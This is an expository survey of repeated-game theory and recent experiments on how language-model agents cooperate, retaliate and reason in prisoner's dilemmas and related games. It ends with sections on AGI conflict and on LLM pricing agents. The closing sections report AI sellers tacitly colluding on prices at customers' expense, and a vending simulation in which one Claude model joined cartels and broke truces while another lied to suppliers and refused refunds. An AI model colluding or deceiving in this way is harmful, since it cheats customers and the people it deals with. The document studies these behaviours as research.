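Near-best play, in which players settle for nearly the best payoff, is the rival to the reputation explanation that is hardest to rule out. Benoît and Krishna observed in 1996 that models of near-best play and models with uncertain types both match behaviour near the end of a game better than models of endless play do. A subject who delays defecting until round 7 to protect a reputation makes the same moves as one who delays because defecting sooner would gain little. In the eight-round game with the smaller temptation to defect, some of the most popular strategies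 earned only slightly less than the best available.

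## What language-model agents do in repeated games

Experimenters can only guess what human players expect of each other, but they have more control over language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models respond to written prompts, so a researcher can have one play a repeated game by writing out the payoffs and the moves so far, asking for the next move, and adding each round's moves to the prompt. The researcher knows exactly what information about the game the model has received, including whether it has been told when the game will end. Recent experiments have mostly used this control to measure how often models cooperate, and they reveal less about why.

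### Whether the model knows when the game ends

Backward induction needs a last round that both players know about. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, show how easily an experiment can fail to provide one. They had seven models play four games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players could send each other messages. The first version of their paper described games of random length with an upper limit that the players knew, and it compared the models' play with the constant defection that backward induction implies. When they checked what they had run, they found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds and that the prompt had given the number of the current round but not of the last.

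The models cooperated at rates of 89 to 95 per cent through round 15. Because they didn't know that round 15 was the last, this isn't the clear departure from selfish rationality that it would otherwise have been. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in a game without a known end. With the payoffs in this experiment, equivalent to a = 2 and b = −0.5, two grim-trigger players have reason to cooperate whenever they think another round is at least 50 per cent likely. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore withdrew the comparison with backward induction.

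Their audit also found that the software had recorded some moves the models never chose. A limit on answer length had cut some models off before they named a move, and the software had filled in a fixed move without flagging it. A model that never answered could therefore have appeared to follow a very steady strategy. The error invalidated the published results for one model, Kimi K2, and affected measurements in all four games.

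### Three ways to play a ten-round game

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) avoids both problems. The study tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Affonso classes ten of these as cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public-goods games (in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot) and three other social dilemmas. The prompt gives the total number of rounds, which is ten, along with the current round and all earlier moves. It labels the moves with arbitrary letters so that words like "cooperate" can't influence the answer. Affonso excludes trials in which the software can't read the answer, which make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

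Average cooperation in these games ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination games and in games that reward thinking several steps ahead, so strategic skill probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Affonso attributes this to differences in training, but the study compares finished models, so it can't show which part of the training matters.

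Models' play in the last round distinguishes three patterns. The table gives cooperation rates for one model of each kind, and its last column shows what a player would score against tit-for-tat by following the pattern exactly. The scores are for a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

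| Pattern | Example | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Score against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect in the last round | Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | 32 |
| Cooperate to the end | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 30 |
| Defect throughout | GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 14 |

Only the first pattern looks like reputation-building. In 61 games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Affonso compares this to the 1982 equilibrium, in which a selfish player cooperates while a good reputation is still useful. The model's written reasoning also suggests this, since it often mentioned trust and reputation up to round 9 and then switched to terms for strategy and defection.

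The pattern has simpler explanations, however. Affonso tested the nine most advanced models, including Gemini 3 Pro, only against programs that followed fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger or constant defection. These programs have no beliefs for a reputation to influence. Against tit-for-tat, defecting only in round 10 is the best reply, since it scores 32 while defecting from round 9 scores 30. The prompt did not reveal what the opponent was, so the model may have been protecting its reputation. But it may also have inferred from the earlier moves that it was facing tit-for-tat, or learned from its training text that players should defect in the last round. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which played other models as well as fixed programs, also stopped cooperating abruptly at the end. The pattern therefore isn't limited to games against fixed programs, but its cause remains unclear.

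Claude Opus 4.6 behaved more like the tit-for-tat player in the 1982 model than like the rational player who imitates it. Its cooperation rate fell after round 1 largely because some of its opponents defected. It cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent after an opponent defected. Its cooperation rate hardly changed between rounds 9 and 10, although nobody could punish a defection in round 10. Some of the people in the month-long experiment by Mao and his colleagues played this way too.

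Affonso suggests that such models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and notes that their reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But the study can't rule out that they don't apply backward induction to this kind of choice. They may also be playing a near-best strategy, because cooperating with tit-for-tat in the last round gives up only 2 points out of 32. Not all of Anthropic's larger models show this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell from 60.9 per cent in round 9 to 32.2 per cent in round 10, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, stayed at 58.9 per cent.

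GPT-5 Nano plays almost exactly as the theory predicts for two perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational. Many of its opponents were not such players, though, and against tit-for-tat its strategy earns less than half the available payoff. The output Affonso quotes describes defection as the dominant strategy, which is an argument about a single round. The model may be treating each round as a separate game, without reasoning back from the last one. A player who reasoned carefully about the whole game would first ask whether the opponent was likely to return cooperation.

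Limited memory doesn't explain any of the three patterns. Neyman's mechanism works only if players have to count the rounds themselves, and the prompt gives every model the full history and the current round number.

The rates by round pool all ten cooperation games, so they don't measure behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma alone. In one of the four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, two players could average 3.5 points by taking turns exploiting each other, but only 3 by cooperating steadily. In another game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded, and backward induction doesn't predict defection. Gemini 3 Pro's abrupt fall to zero in the last round is too large to be explained by pooling the games, but small differences between models may depend on it.

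Affonso also classifies models by how they respond to the opponent's previous move. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, cooperated after 83.6 per cent of cooperative moves and 0.3 per cent of defections. Affonso calls such models grudge-holders and compares them to grim trigger. But these averages don't distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat, which also defects straight after a defection, because they don't show whether a model forgives an opponent who starts cooperating again. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B fitted neither strategy. It cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent), which no standard theory predicts.

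### How cooperation changes from one version to the next

Cooperation also changed sharply between versions of the same product. The next table shows each line of models separately because Affonso used the same kinds of opponent within each line.

| Line of models | Cooperation rate, from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | 50.3% (GPT-4o), 38.5% (GPT-4.1), 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI, Nano | 15.1% (GPT-4.1), 1.5% (GPT-5) |
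| OpenAI, full size | 53.7% (GPT-4.1), 23.0% (GPT-5.3), 48.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Google, Gemini Flash | 8.3% (2.0), 28.5% (2.5), 56.8% (3) |
| Google, Gemini Pro | 56.2% (3), 35.7% (3.1) |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet | 69.0% (4.5), 70.9% (4.6) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus | 70.4% (4.5), 71.5% (4.6) |

Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation among OpenAI's models and a nearly sevenfold rise among Google's. The 33-fold figure compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell about eightfold, which is still a very large change. Neither company's models moved steadily in one direction. GPT-5.4 cooperated twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. How one version played is therefore weak evidence of how the next will play.

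Comparisons between lines are less reliable. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent, and Affonso suggests that cooperation may increase with capability. But Haiku played other models as well as fixed programs, and its opponents had just cooperated in only half of the rounds, compared with 72 per cent for Opus. If Opus had met cooperation as rarely as Haiku did and responded in the same way as before, its rate after round 1 would have been about 49 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for Haiku. That is a gap of 12 points instead of 31. (The correction is rough, because how often an opponent cooperates depends partly on how the model treats it.)

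### When a longer history leads to less cooperation

Aumann and Sorin expected long memories to discourage cooperation among rational players. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer record of past play has a similar effect on language models. They used seven open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with the most recent 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds included in the prompt. The researchers told the models to maximise their long-run total and said there was always a 99 per cent chance of another round.

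The models played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs equivalent to a = 2 and b = −1
- a three-player public-goods game
- the traveler's dilemma, in which both players do well by making high claims but each gains by slightly undercutting the other
- a trust game, in which only one of the two players is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation

Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed high in the other ten. Some of the declines were small. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate in the trust game fell from 37.8 to 34.8 per cent as the history grew from two rounds to 80. Others were much larger, such as GPT-OSS-120B's fall from 75.4 to 4 per cent in the public-goods game.

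In the prisoner's dilemma, only two of the seven models cooperated less. The table shows their rates for some of the history lengths.

| Past rounds shown | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 81.7% | 2.7% to 54.4% |
| 1 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 96.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 93.6% | 99.9% to 100% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| 80 | 20.6% | 85.3% | 100% |

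The jump between the first two rows is expected from theory, because players who can't see any earlier move can neither reward cooperation nor punish defection, while one round of history is enough for tit-for-tat. Theory gives no reason for cooperation to fall after that, since a player can always ignore the older rounds. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell mostly between two and ten rounds of history, so even a short record was enough to reduce it.

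Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to defections accumulating in the prompt. Sooner or later a player defects for no good reason, and the other retaliates. When the prompt shows only two rounds, both moves soon disappear from it and the players can start afresh. When it shows 80, the defections remain visible long afterwards, and the models keep defecting in response. Chance events early in a game can then decide how the rest of it goes. In the public-goods game, Llama-4-Scout-17B's results varied far more from run to run with 80 rounds of history than with two.

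The results are in the direction Aumann and Sorin expected, but they don't test their theorem, which concerns games of common interests and rational players who are afraid to experiment. They don't test Neyman's theorem either, because these games had no known last round to count up to. With a 99 per cent chance of another round, even perfectly rational players with unlimited memory could cooperate throughout. The number of past rounds in a prompt is also a different quantity from the number of internal states in an automaton.

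Half of the ten stable combinations were in the prisoner's dilemma. Liu and colleagues describe the stable combinations as immune to the effects of long histories. In the models' reasoning with 80 rounds of history, forward-looking terms made up 50 per cent of the terms they counted in the stable combinations and 34 per cent in the declining ones, and the rest were about following the record or avoiding risk. But the players in the five stable prisoner's dilemmas almost never defected once they could see a previous round, so their histories were almost entirely cooperative. This shows that the models don't start conflicts in this game, but it doesn't show whether they could recover from one. GPT-OSS-120B was perfectly stable in the prisoner's dilemma, yet its cooperation in the trust game fell from 92.7 to 7.3 per cent.

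### Testing whether the content of the history matters

A longer history makes the prompt longer and also exposes more past defections. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced most of it with invented records of mutual cooperation. When only the last two rounds were real, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. It recovered less when they restored more of the real history. So the models were responding to what the record contained, and a long prompt alone did not stop them cooperating.

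A reasonable player would respond to the altered record too, because 78 rounds of cooperation, or a long run of defections, are good grounds to expect more of the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models misread their histories. The outcome with the real record does look like a mistake, because two copies of one model stay in a conflict that leaves both worse off, although either could offer to end it at little risk when the game is likely to last many more rounds.

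When one copy of a model was shown two rounds of history and the other was shown 80, the copy with the longer history generally cooperated less and so kept the conflict going. For Llama-4-Scout-17B in the trust game, the difference was 28 percentage points. In three-player groups of GPT-OSS-20B playing the public-goods game, a single player with a short history cooperated 33 percentage points more than the two with long histories. It kept cooperating to some extent even though the others gave it little reason to.

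Liu and colleagues also tried to change how a model reasons. They collected written reasoning from the public-goods game, selected the passages about long-term benefits, and trained Mistral-7B further on them. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation in that game rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent. Cooperation also rose in the three games that were not part of the extra training. For example, it rose from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 85.3 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma.

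Since 98 per cent of the selected passages ended in a decision to cooperate, Mistral-7B may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces this possibility without eliminating it. What the model learned transferred to games with different rules and labels, so it is less likely to have only memorised an answer, but a general habit of cooperating would transfer too. A good test would be a game in which looking ahead favours defection, such as a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

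### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

If models cooperate only because they reason badly, better reasoning should make them defect more. Liu and colleagues cite two 2025 papers whose results fit this prediction, *Corrupted by Reasoning* by Piedrahita and co-authors and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* by Li and Shirado. Both found that models built to reason at length before answering can cooperate less than models that answer directly.

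Liu and colleagues compared how models played when they had to write out their reasoning and when they gave only a decision. The difference was largest for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game with 80 rounds of history. It cooperated in every round when it gave only a decision and in 6.9 per cent of rounds when it reasoned first. The written reasoning often lists the opponent's past defections, which may make retaliation easier to justify.

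The results were more mixed across all 28 combinations with 80 rounds of history. Average cooperation was lower with written reasoning in 17, higher in four and the same in seven, and several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the public-goods game without reasoning, but contributed 53 per cent of the time with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning made no difference to five of the seven models. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation collapsed in that game with or without reasoning. Without it, cooperation fell from 96.8 to 25.3 per cent as the history grew from two rounds to 80.

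When reasoning did reduce cooperation in these games, it did not bring the models closer to perfectly rational play. Rational players can cooperate when another round is always likely, and both copies of Llama-3.3-70B earned less in the trust game after reasoning than before. Games with a known last round are a better test, because a selfish player who reasons correctly has a reason to defect at the end. Affonso's ten-round games have a known last round, and three pairs of models allow a comparison.

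| Standard version | Cooperation rate | Reasoning version | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | Claude Haiku 4.5 Thinking | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0% | DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% |

All three reasoning versions did better than their standard counterparts in the games that reward thinking several steps ahead, yet none cooperated much less, and DeepSeek R1 cooperated more. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but they are evidence against the idea that models cooperate in these games only because they reason too little.

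### The experiment that is missing

To test the reputation account, an experimenter has to change what the player believes about the opponent and keep everything else the same, as Andreoni and Miller did with their tit-for-tat computer. None of the experiments with language models described above does this. Affonso varied the opponent's actual strategy but told the models nothing about it, so they could learn it only by playing.

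*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares how models play with fixed and changing partners. Five small open models played 100 rounds, either with one partner or with partners who, according to the prompt, changed every round. In an earlier experiment, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with fixed partners but only 28.5 per cent with changing ones, because a reputation is of little use with someone they won't play again. Most of the models showed no such drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners (50 per cent) than with a fixed one (28 per cent).

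This suggests that some small models cooperate from habit, whether or not a reputation could benefit them. The evidence is weak, however, because the study is small and its prompt told the models that they were human decision-makers with a limited ability to work out the best strategy. That instruction could have made them ignore the incentives.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) changed the opponent's strategy mid-game. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation fell sharply. This shows that the models react to what an opponent does, as any tit-for-tat player would, but it doesn't show what they expected beforehand. The paper also contradicts itself on whether models or people adapt faster, and it compares the models with only ten people. Some games had a known length of 50 rounds and others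 ended at random, but the results are not reported separately. Comparing them would have been a useful test of backward induction.

A direct test would tell a model the number of rounds and that its opponent is a tit-for-tat program with probability q and otherwise another selfish player. The games would have to be longer than ten rounds. With payoffs like those in Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, the 1982 theorem's guarantee that a selfish player will imitate tit-for-tat holds only while more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain. For the guarantee to cover any part of a ten-round game, q must be above three quarters. In a 100-round game with a q of 0.1, the guarantee holds until 62 rounds remain.

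The researchers could then vary q and see whether cooperation changes with it. A model that cooperates equally often at every value of q would be acting from habit or principle, like a commitment type. If a model cooperates more as q rises and also stops cooperating before the end, that would be much better evidence for reputation-building than Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defection. The model might not act on the stated probability, since its training may have given it different expectations about other players. Researchers should therefore compare different values of q for the same model, and they would have to repeat the comparison with each new version. The newest models in Affonso's study, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out before mid-2026, and their successors may play quite differently.

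## Whether the conditions for cooperation hold for AI agents

The case for reassurance is that backward induction leads to universal defection only under demanding conditions. The players must be perfectly rational and know which round is last. Each must also know that the other is rational, know that the other knows this, and so on, with one level for every round they play. AI agents learn from human writing and from trial and error, so they are unlikely ever to be that rational or that sure of each other. Even slight doubt can sustain cooperation for most of a long game. In the running example, if there is a 1 per cent chance that a player can play only tit-for-tat, a selfish player in that position is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 702 rounds remain. Two agents that interacted once a second would play those last 702 rounds in about twelve minutes.

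Greater capability would not necessarily change this. Suppose better training makes tit-for-tat players ten thousand times rarer, at one in a million. The threshold rises to about seven million rounds, which the same two agents would play in 81 days. A more capable selfish agent is also better at imitating a cooperative one and at seeing what it would lose if it stopped.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that players who doubt their partner's rationality think the partner might be playing tit-for-tat, that the partner stays the same, and that the stakes are similar in every round. Whether these assumptions hold for AI agents depends on how companies build and use the agents.

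### What training makes likely

A small doubt about whether the other player is perfectly rational can support stubbornness as easily as cooperation, depending on which rule that player might be following instead. For an AI agent, the likely rule depends largely on its training.

Training can remove cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model more reward. They rewarded each agent only for its own payoffs, and the method treated the other agent as fixed. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels and two games about dividing goods. The models tended to cooperate at first, but in all three games their rewards fell to what two greedy players would earn. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B,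 which cooperated too readily when set to reason only briefly.

The same researchers then tried Advantage Alignment. This method reinforces moves that also help the other agent when the agent being trained has recently done better than expected, and discourages them when that agent has done worse. The resulting agents cooperated but punished greed, and a selfish agent that trained against a fixed copy of one did not learn to exploit it. So developers can produce the type that the 1982 theorem requires. However, the method uses the other agent's rewards during training. A developer has these when training a model against itself, but probably not when the opponent belongs to a competitor.

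The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may also reduce cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open models before and after this training, with copies of each playing 200 rounds. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, a player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. With the last 40 rounds visible, the raw models cooperated about 54 per cent of the time. This fell to 13 to 16 per cent after training on example answers, and to 9 to 12 per cent after further training on preferences or rewards. Across six games, showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered average cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the raw models, 8 after training on example answers and 11 after the further training.

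The raw models may have had no cooperative habit for training to destroy. Their cooperation rate in this game stayed near one half when the researchers altered the payoffs, so they may have been doing little more than guessing. Training may have given them a selfish policy where they previously had none.

Results for larger models are more hopeful, at least when their partners are generous. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested reasoning models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and reports average cooperation of 91 per cent with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. A selfish partner therefore has good reason to behave generously toward such a model. However, reasoning models cooperated less in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, even though players could join an institution that enforced contributions.

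A few conditional cooperators among AI agents are enough for cooperation when tit-for-tat is the only unusual rule a player might be following. If extortionate agents are just as common, a selfish agent may gain more by imitating them, and the 1982 theorem doesn't establish which rule selfish agents will imitate.

### Meeting again, and remembering

A reputation is useful only if the same partner comes back and recognises the agent. A shopping agent may deal with a seller only once. A company may replace a model within months, and a new copy may have no record of what earlier copies did unless somebody provides it.

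Cooperation can survive frequent replacement of agents, since grim trigger works in the running example whenever the chance of another round is at least one-third. False identities are a greater threat. If everyone cooperates with strangers, an agent that can defect and return under a new name gets 1.5 in every round instead of 1, so other agents would be foolish to keep trusting strangers. They can protect themselves by defecting in the first round with any newcomer. An agent that keeps changing its name then alternates between 0 and 1.5, averaging 0.75, and does better by keeping its name and cooperating.

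Honest newcomers have to go through the same first round. They lose 1 per cent of the gains from cooperation if each relationship lasts 100 rounds, and all of those gains if each pair of agents meets only once.

Having many copies of a model could make up for short relationships between agents. If all the copies share one public record, a thousand single deals can build one reputation, and two widely used models would in effect be playing a long repeated game. However, each copy would have to act to protect that reputation, while the customer using it may care only about the deal at hand.

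Neyman's mechanism needs players with too little memory to count the rounds, but they must still remember enough to recognise a partner. An agent that can look up its past dealings can usually see how many there have been, and if the operator states the round number, the agent doesn't need to count. Limits on an agent's records are therefore more likely to make it forget a partner than to stop it from finding the last round.

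A better argument for optimism is that few commercial relationships have a last round that both sides know in advance. That is a good reason to expect cooperation, but it does not depend on imperfect rationality.

### One round worth more than all the others

In the running example, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 0.5 in any round. Now suppose that the game has no fixed end and a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so that steady cooperation from any round onwards is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to each player. Suppose also that, in round 50 only, defecting on a cooperator gives the defector A instead of 1.5, and any defection ends the game, perhaps because one agent can disable the other.

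If A is 99, cooperation can survive, because a player gets 100 by continuing and 99 by defecting. If A is 101, defecting earns 101 instead of 100 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector, so both players defect and neither collects the prize. Round 50 is then a known last round, so backward induction removes cooperation from the 49 rounds before it as well, and the payoff each player can expect from the whole game falls from 100 to 0.

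Uncertainty about a player's type can sustain cooperation in the early rounds but not in the decisive one. If there is a 30 per cent chance that ROW can play only tit-for-tat, one equilibrium has both players cooperating through round 48. A selfish ROW defects in round 49. If ROW cooperates in that round, COL knows that he is the tit-for-tat player and defects in round 50 to collect the payoff of 101.

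Patience does not help sustain cooperation if the gain from defecting is permanent. An agent that can take the other's share for good might get 2 per round instead of 1, which is worth twice as much at any discount factor.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing a large exchange into small ones. Spreading the prize of 101 evenly over 202 rounds adds only 0.5 to the temptation in each, and grim trigger then works if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. But control of a computer system or a weapon may not be divisible in this way.

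A related danger appears in a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems that match people at most intellectual tasks. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes a country that attacks a rival now because it expects the rival to become much stronger. The rival could prevent the war if it could credibly commit to not growing stronger or to paying compensation.

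### When agents can inspect each other

AI agents might be able to make such promises credible by showing each other their code or their weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Inspection would also remove the doubt that the 1982 theorem depends on.

In the game of 1,000 rounds with q = 0.1, COL could secure 927 without knowing what kind of player ROW was. If she inspects him and both know it, her expected total falls to about 100. One time in ten she finds a tit-for-tat player and gets 1,000.5. Otherwise she finds a selfish player, backward induction applies, and she gets 0. She would do better not to inspect him, or to do it without ROW finding out, since cooperation can continue while he is unsure what she knows.

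AI agents may lose their doubt about each other's rationality even if they don't reveal their code. Anyone who can rent the same model can test in advance how it behaves, including in a last round.

Agents that can read each other may be able to cooperate without any doubt about each other's rationality. Suppose each player submits a program to choose its move, and each program can read the other. One such program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, each gets 1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. This works even in a single round. Clifton cites a more general result by Kalai and co-authors, in which agents that can make conditional commitments and randomise together can reach any efficient outcome that gives each more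 than it can guarantee alone.

If an agent inspects the other and finds a near-identical copy, a commitment may be unnecessary. Clifton notes that some theories of rational choice favour cooperation between sufficiently similar agents, because each can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. In the running example, an agent that reasons this way cooperates if it thinks the probability that the other will make the same choice is above 5/7. Two copies with different instructions from rival owners might not be similar enough to meet that threshold.

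It is easy to check that two programs are identical, but hard to predict what a large neural network will do in a new situation. An agent must also be sure that the program it inspected is the one running. Clifton gives three reasons why even AGIs might fail to solve such problems. Building more transparent agents could take time, allowing a competitor to get ahead. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design trustworthy successors. And some agents may be too complex for others to verify. He also warns that a partial improvement could make matters worse, because agents that can make more credible threats may carry them out more often.

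### Why rational agents might still fight

Clifton mainly asks why agents that maximise their expected payoffs would choose conflict when another outcome is better for all of them. He finds three main causes. They may have private information that they prefer not to reveal, such as how willing they are to fight. They may be unable to commit to a peaceful agreement, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Or they may fail to coordinate, especially by making commitments that clash.

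Better commitment technology doesn't remove the last of these. Suppose two agents divide a pie worth 1, and each can irrevocably demand 0.6 before learning what the other has done. An uncommitted agent accepts 0.4 from a committed one, and two uncommitted agents split the pie equally. If both commit, both get nothing. Committing has the higher expected payoff for an agent that thinks the other is more than 80 per cent likely to stay uncommitted. If both agents believe this, both commit and they lose the whole pie, even though each chose correctly given its beliefs. Clifton suggests adding fallback commitments, which would start a second round of bargaining if the first demands clashed.

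He finds further causes of conflict among agents that fall short of this ideal or have unusual preferences. An AI system might learn human biases, such as the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Training that ranks agents against each other could also select for spite. In the running example, an agent that cares only about the difference between the two payoffs gets 0 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, but 2.5 from defecting on a cooperator. Since it values mutual cooperation no more than mutual defection, a longer future gives it no reason to cooperate.

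Unforgiving agents might also persist. Clifton cites a simple bargaining model by Abreu and Sethi in which such agents survive evolution when being more rational carries a penalty. Penalties on reasoning can therefore preserve obstinate agents as well as tit-for-tat, which can survive when counting is penalized.

Clifton thinks that pure spite and complete refusal to forgive are unlikely, but milder versions would still leave fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The best reply is that the human writing that could pass on biases also passes on habits of fairness and promise-keeping. His taxonomy covers ways conflict could arise without estimating how often it would. The cooperation theorems have a similar limitation because they take the mix of types as given.

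### When cooperation harms somebody else

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma don't include effects on anyone outside the game. Two firms that avoid a price war, for example, cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. In experiments, language-model sellers have done this without communicating.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four models set prices for four competing firms over 200 periods. The models were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 2.05. At the higher price, 24 per cent of potential customers bought nothing, compared with 2 per cent at the lower. Each firm still had a strong incentive to defect, because it could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50 if the other three charged 2.05.

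Markets of four Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion, markets of four Gemini sellers 72 per cent and markets of four DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices rose above even the monopoly price. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five.

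In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which conditions this kind of cooperation needs. Their AI sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted seller | 10% |
| Two sellers with unequal access to price data | 7% |
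| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Most of these results fit repeated-game theory. Future punishment deters a short-sighted seller less, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably tell when to punish. Unequal capability made almost no difference, and the larger model led while the smaller one followed. Having more sellers doesn't reliably prevent collusion, though, since collusion was strong in Lee's four-seller Claude and Gemini markets.

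Reasoning about retaliation seems to be part of the cause of collusion between LLM pricing agents. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), researchers implanted concerns about price wars in the models' reasoning, and prices rose significantly. Collusion can also result without anyone intending it. According to *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), prompts refined only to increase profit made collusion more stable, and the effect carried over to new markets.

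Whether models keep prices high also depends on how firms deploy them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Models could keep prices high when they set a price each period and saw an unsummarised record of recent periods, including their rivals' prices. They moved towards competition when they saw only a summary and chose a range of prices for many periods at a time. The two arrangements differed in several ways, so the summary may not be the only reason for the different results.

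Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could restrict data-sharing between sellers and encourage them to use different algorithms. These measures would also make it harder for agents to recognise partners and punish cheating in settings where people want them to cooperate. A more selective remedy would be to build agents that cooperate in general but refuse to join cartels.

There is some evidence that developers can build a departure from pure profit-seeking into an AI agent. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), models run competing vending machines in a simulation. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, and according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it also broke 11 truces. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Its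 opponents in those games did not collude either, so it may have faced less temptation. Andon Labs also found that Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers.
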